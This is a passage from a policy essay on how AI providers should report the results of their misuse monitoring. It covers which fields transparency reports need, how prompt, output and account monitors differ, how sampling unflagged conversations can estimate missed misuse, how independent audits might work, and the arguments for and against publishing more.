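| Unit | Whether the figure counts messages, conversations, files, reports, accounts or people, and how it treats repeats |
| Coverage | Which products the monitor covers, and what share of all traffic it scans |
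| Method and timing | What kind of monitor or tip led to the case, and whether it came before, during or after the answer |
| Stage | Separate numbers for flags, human reviews, confirmed violations and each type of action |
| Denominator | The total number of the same units, for the same products and period |
| Reason | Confirmed violations and actions under each rule |
| Errors | Precision, false positive rate and recall, with sample sizes and methods |
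| Changes | Any change in the other seven fields, with earlier periods recalculated |

Repeat penalties matter most in figures on accounts. Jodel, a social media app, may ban the same account several times, so it publishes both the number of penalties and the number of accounts penalised. OpenAI's new 24-hour suspensions could create the same problem. If OpenAI suspended an account five times and then banned it, that would add six to a count of penalties but only one to a count of accounts.

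A transparency report should give separate counts for initial flags, human reviews and confirmed violations, because comparing companies that publish different stages is misleading. The hypothetical provider in the first section, with its second monitor, would report about 50,900 initial flags, 1,310 human reviews and 810 confirmed violations. If it published only its flags, it would seem to have about 63 times as much misuse as an identical company that published only its confirmed violations.

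Providers may regard their user numbers as a commercial secret, but a rounded figure would be enough to put ban counts in context. Rounding a user count to one significant figure changes it by about a third at most, which is too little to obscure an eightfold rise in bans.

Companies' rules differ so much that their reasons for enforcement action are hard to compare. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) found 127 different restrictions in the policies of 30 developers. Anthropic's policy had 69 of them, OpenAI's had 46 and Writer's had 14. Of the policies, 26 explicitly prohibited misinformation, but only nine mentioned political content. A company that forbids writing campaign material will record violations that another company would treat as ordinary use.

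Providers could solve much of this by reporting on child sexual abuse, fraud, hacking, weapons and violence under shared definitions, with one more line for each provider's other rules. Bans for reasons unrelated to harmful use, such as logging in from an unsupported country, need a separate line. Each provider should also say whether an account that broke two rules is counted twice, because double counting would make the categories add up to more than the total.

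Providers should measure the precision of their enforcement, meaning the share of actions that were correct, rather than rely on appeals, which cover only people who complained. They should measure it separately for each type of action, because a wrongful ban does more harm than a wrongful warning. An average can also hide a monitor's poor performance for a particular group. For example, it would have hidden how badly OpenAI's image classifier worked on images of abuse of Black children.

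Even the transparency index shows why changes in definition matter. Its average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, probably in part because Wan and colleagues had rewritten the test, leaving only nine of the 100 questions unchanged and making some others stricter. Some companies also withdrew information they had published before, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a decline in transparency over that year.

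When AI providers change what they count, they often can't recalculate old figures because they have deleted the conversations. They can instead publish both the old and the new count for one period. When Anthropic switched its child-safety figures from counting pieces of content to counting reports, publishing both numbers for a single half-year would have connected the two series.

### Prompts, outputs and accounts

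Several fields need different answers depending on what the monitor reads.

| Field | Prompt monitoring | Output monitoring | Account monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | A message or uploaded file | An answer or tool action | An account or group of linked accounts |
| Denominator | Prompts scanned | Outputs scanned | Accounts active in the period |
| Timing | Usually before the answer | During or after the answer | Hours to months later |
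| Meaning of a confirmed violation | Someone asked for forbidden help | The model gave forbidden help | The pattern of use broke the rules |
| Usual action | Refusal | Stopping or withholding the answer | Warning, suspension or ban |
| Sample for finding missed misuse | Unflagged prompts | Unflagged outputs | Unflagged accounts, with their history |

A provider should never add together its totals for flagged prompts, flagged outputs and banned accounts. Suppose a fraudster sends 20 requests for scam emails. The prompt monitor flags 12 requests, the output monitor flags all five harmful answers the model gives, and the provider bans the account. Adding these up gives 18 cases of misuse by one person. If the provider then installs a second output monitor that flags the same five answers, the total rises to 23 although the misuse has not changed.

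The same numbers are informative when reported separately. If 20 harmful requests produced five harmful answers, the model's other safeguards failed a quarter of the time. The provider could also publish the overlap, such as how many flagged outputs followed a flagged prompt and how many accounts sent those prompts. Flags from a classifier that scores the prompt and output together need a separate line, since they belong in neither the prompt count nor the output count.

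### Looking for missed misuse

To estimate recall on live traffic, a provider can have people read a random sample of the conversations that no monitor flagged. If a share p of unflagged conversations contains misuse, the chance that a random sample of n conversations contains none is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−np)

If a share p of all conversations involves misuse, a random sample of n conversations has about a 5% chance of containing no misuse when np is 3. When a sample contains none, statisticians therefore use 3/n as a rough upper limit for the true share, with 95% confidence. For a sample of 30,000 conversations, the limit is 0.01%, or 10,000 in every 100 million.

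This is a weak result for rare harms. The monitor in the first section caught 900 of 1,000 harmful conversations and missed the other 100 among 100 million. A sample of 30,000 would almost certainly contain none of those 100. The provider could conclude only that it had missed between 0 and 10,000 harmful conversations, so its recall could be anywhere from about 8% to 100%. At five minutes per conversation, the review would take 2,500 hours.

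The method works much better for common misuse. If the sample contained 30 scam emails, the provider could estimate that about 0.1% of unflagged conversations involved such scams, with a plausible range of roughly 0.07% to 0.14%. A provider should therefore publish the sample size and the number of cases found for each harm, because without them readers can't judge how much misuse could remain when a provider reports finding none.

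A provider can find more missed cases by sampling conversations that scored just below the threshold. Suppose a million out of 100 million conversations scored in that range, and a sample of 30,000 of them contained 15 cases of misuse. The full million would then contain about 500 cases. But this sample can't detect misuse in conversations to which the monitor gave very low scores, so the other 99 million need their own sample. Even if a sample of 30,000 of those contained no misuse, there could still be as many as 9,900 missed cases among them.

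Language models make larger samples affordable. At Clio's 2024 cost of $49 per 100,000 conversations, processing 3 million would cost about $1,500, and people would read only those the model flagged. If the model could detect all misuse and found none, the upper limit would fall to 100 in 100 million, or to 200 if it could detect only half. The model may also miss the same misuse as the original monitor, so the provider should use a different model from the monitor's and test it on known cases.

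Reviewers who sample single conversations will miss tasks that someone has split across several conversations or accounts. To find those, they need a random sample of accounts with their recent history, or of groups of accounts that send related requests. They can't sample traffic that the provider hasn't stored, so the report should state what share of traffic falls under zero data retention.

### Who could check the figures

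Bernard notes that outsiders can rarely verify the figures in social media companies' reports. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) identifies a similar gap in laws on training data, which require companies to disclose information without a means of ensuring that it is accurate. The Digital Services Act requires independent audits of the largest online platforms, but only those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and Anthropic says it has far fewer.

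An auditor could check much of a review of randomly sampled conversations without reading any private chats. The auditor would draw the sample after the reporting period ended, so the provider could not prepare for it. The provider's approved reviewers would read and label the conversations. The auditor would then compare the labels with the access log to check that the reviewers had opened and judged every one.

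To test the reviewers, the auditor could mix invented conversations with real ones, and only the auditor would know the correct labels for the invented ones. If the reviewers recognised 80 of 100 planted scams, the auditor could estimate that they had missed about a fifth of the real ones. This estimate would be too low if the planted scams were more obvious than real ones, which is a risk when the auditor has never read real traffic. People who have investigated fraud could help write the planted scams.

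An employee of the provider or a model on its systems still has to read conversations that gave no cause for suspicion. The provider can reduce this intrusion by first removing names and account details. Asking users to volunteer their chats would avoid the intrusion, but fraudsters are unlikely to offer theirs. Giving the raw sample of conversations to a government regulator would be worse for privacy, because officials might use what they read for other purposes.

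### Anthropic's newest half-year, field by field

Anthropic publishes more about its bans than most competitors do, but the page still leaves much of each field empty.

| Field | Published for January to June 2026 | Missing |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Accounts banned; reports sent to NCMEC | Number of people; treatment of repeated bans |
| Coverage | Child-safety scanning covers Anthropic's own services | Products covered by the ban count; share of traffic scanned |
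| Method and timing | Hash-matching and classifiers for child safety; unspecified "detections and monitoring" for bans | Bans by method; time from misuse to ban |
| Stage | 11.4 million bans | Flags, human reviews, confirmed violations, warnings and suspensions |
| Denominator | None | Active accounts; images scanned |
| Reason | Policies whose violation can lead to a ban | Number of bans under each policy or rule |
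| Errors | 398,000 appeals; 42,000 overturned bans | Precision, false positive rate and recall |
| Changes | Links to earlier figures | Explanation of changes; recalculated earlier figures |

Anthropic (2026) lists warnings and suspensions among its possible responses to a violation but reports a number only for bans. Anthropic's other publications don't supply the missing information. Its *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) describes cases from December 2025 to August 2026, so readers can't match them to the half-year that the ban figure covers. The European report covers an earlier period and only some features.

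In its figures for July to December 2025, Anthropic already gives separate counts of government requests for data, the accounts they concerned and the requests that led it to provide data. A similar table for misuse would show how many accounts its monitors flagged, how many a person reviewed and how many the company banned.

Anthropic could add the two most useful missing figures, active accounts and bans by reason, from records it probably has. It must know roughly how many accounts were active, and it needs some reason for each ban to judge an appeal. Readers could then see whether bans had grown faster than use, and whether the new bans were mostly for fraud, bulk sign-ups or living in an unsupported country.

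Measuring wrongful bans would take more work, but not an enormous amount. Suppose reviewers re-examined 1,000 randomly chosen bans and found 30 mistakes. They would estimate an error rate of about 3%, or roughly 340,000 wrongful bans, with a plausible range of 230,000 to 490,000. The appeals alone can't show whether the true number was closer to 42,000 or to 1.2 million.

### Objections to publishing more

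Companies have good reason to worry that disclosure helps people evade their monitors. If a provider announced that it caught 95% of scams in English and 40% in Vietnamese, scammers would know which language to use. If users knew that three violations led to suspension, they could stop at two. Google told Wan's team that it keeps the amount of computing used for training secret because numbers that look harmless separately can reveal more in combination. The same is true of details about a detector.

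Most of the missing fields carry little of this risk. An attacker learns almost nothing useful from the number of active accounts or the share of bans that were for fraud. Companies also publish far more sensitive details when they choose to. Cunningham and colleagues described the structure of Anthropic's weapons monitor, how it weighs its two scores, and how long red-teamers took to break it. Wan and colleagues believe that companies can describe their protections against model theft at the level their index requires with little or no loss of security. Anthropic and Google both did so, although they cite security as a reason for withholding other information.

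Providers also need to distinguish the signs their monitors look for from the standard staff use to make decisions. The signs can stay secret, but users have a strong claim to know the standard, especially when the decision is whether to call the police. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) found that six major US AI companies did not disclose the factual thresholds for such referrals in any of 27 public documents. None of the six explained whether it tells the user afterwards. Publishing the standard would help a few dangerous people word their messages to avoid a referral, but it would also tell everyone else when a private conversation can reach the police.

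Small counts can also identify people. If a provider reported one referral in Iceland for a threat against a school, local people might work out who it was. Replacing the number with "fewer than 10" helps, but readers can sometimes recover it by subtraction. If a table gives a total of 47 and two of its three categories are 29 and 15, the hidden one must be 3. To prevent this, the provider has to hide a second number or combine categories. A small number is usually harmless when it isn't tied to details such as the place or the type of threat. Anthropic, for example, disclosed that it had received two requests for the content of conversations, covering eight accounts.

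Published figures can also distort the work they measure. A company praised for banning many accounts may start banning accounts in doubtful cases, and one criticised for overturning many bans may reject more appeals. Companies already tailor their disclosures to the way they are graded. Wan and colleagues found that almost every IBM disclosure copied the format of the researchers' example answers. That made IBM's answers easier to compare, but the same habit could lead a provider to tune its monitor to a published test.

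Providers will find it harder to manipulate their figures if they must publish several that are hard to improve together. Banning doubtful cases would raise the ban count but lower the measured precision. Rejecting valid appeals would reduce the number of overturned bans but would not affect an audit of randomly chosen bans. Auditors should also change their planted conversations for each audit. Manipulation would still be possible, so regulators should avoid setting targets for bans or reports.

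The effort of reporting is a stronger objection for small companies. One developer told Wan's team that it was too busy to prepare a report. But Writer and AI21 Labs, both start-ups, scored 72 and 66 on the index, while Google scored 41 and OpenAI 35. Being small doesn't prevent a company from being open, although the index mostly tests for information that takes less work to produce than a random audit.

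The audit is expensive for a small provider because the sample size needed to set a given upper limit on missed misuse barely depends on traffic. A service with a million conversations would need nearly as large a sample as one with 100 million to set a limit of 0.01%, so it could reasonably accept a looser one. If its reviewers spent 250 hours reading 3,000 conversations and found no missed misuse, it could set the limit at about 0.1%, or 1,000 conversations. Exempting small companies altogether would be a mistake, since two of the companion apps with the weakest monitoring in eSafety's inquiry had no trust and safety staff. Every provider could at least publish the counts it already keeps, with a rough number of users.

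### Delays, ranges and confidential annexes

Delaying publication protects details that soon go out of date. A provider could publish a detector's error rates six months late, after fixing the worst weaknesses. But by then the figures may describe a model that few people still use, and some weaknesses last much longer than six months. Providers have little reason to delay publishing the number of users or the number of bans for each reason. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report within a few months of the period it covers, which is soon enough for most purposes.

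Narrow ranges suit small counts and commercially sensitive totals. US companies may report some national security demands only in bands such as 0 to 499, so readers cannot tell one demand from 400. A provider that reported police referrals this way would hide most of what the public wants to know. It could instead report "fewer than 10" for a country and an exact worldwide total, which would protect individuals while still showing whether referrals had risen.

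Some information should go only to a regulator, in a confidential annex. This could include exact thresholds, recall for each detection method and the weaknesses that red-teamers found. Canada's Bill C-34 would similarly split information about police referrals, giving the circumstances to the regulator and the number to the public. The public has to trust that somebody competent has read the annex. A regulator can earn some of that trust by publishing what it checked, whether the company's public figures matched the confidential ones, and any corrections it required.

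Annexes are of little use in countries without such a regulator, and companies may try to move embarrassing figures into them. The law should therefore make publication the default and require a company to give a specific reason for each figure it withholds. Security would be a good reason to withhold a threshold but a poor one to withhold the number of users.
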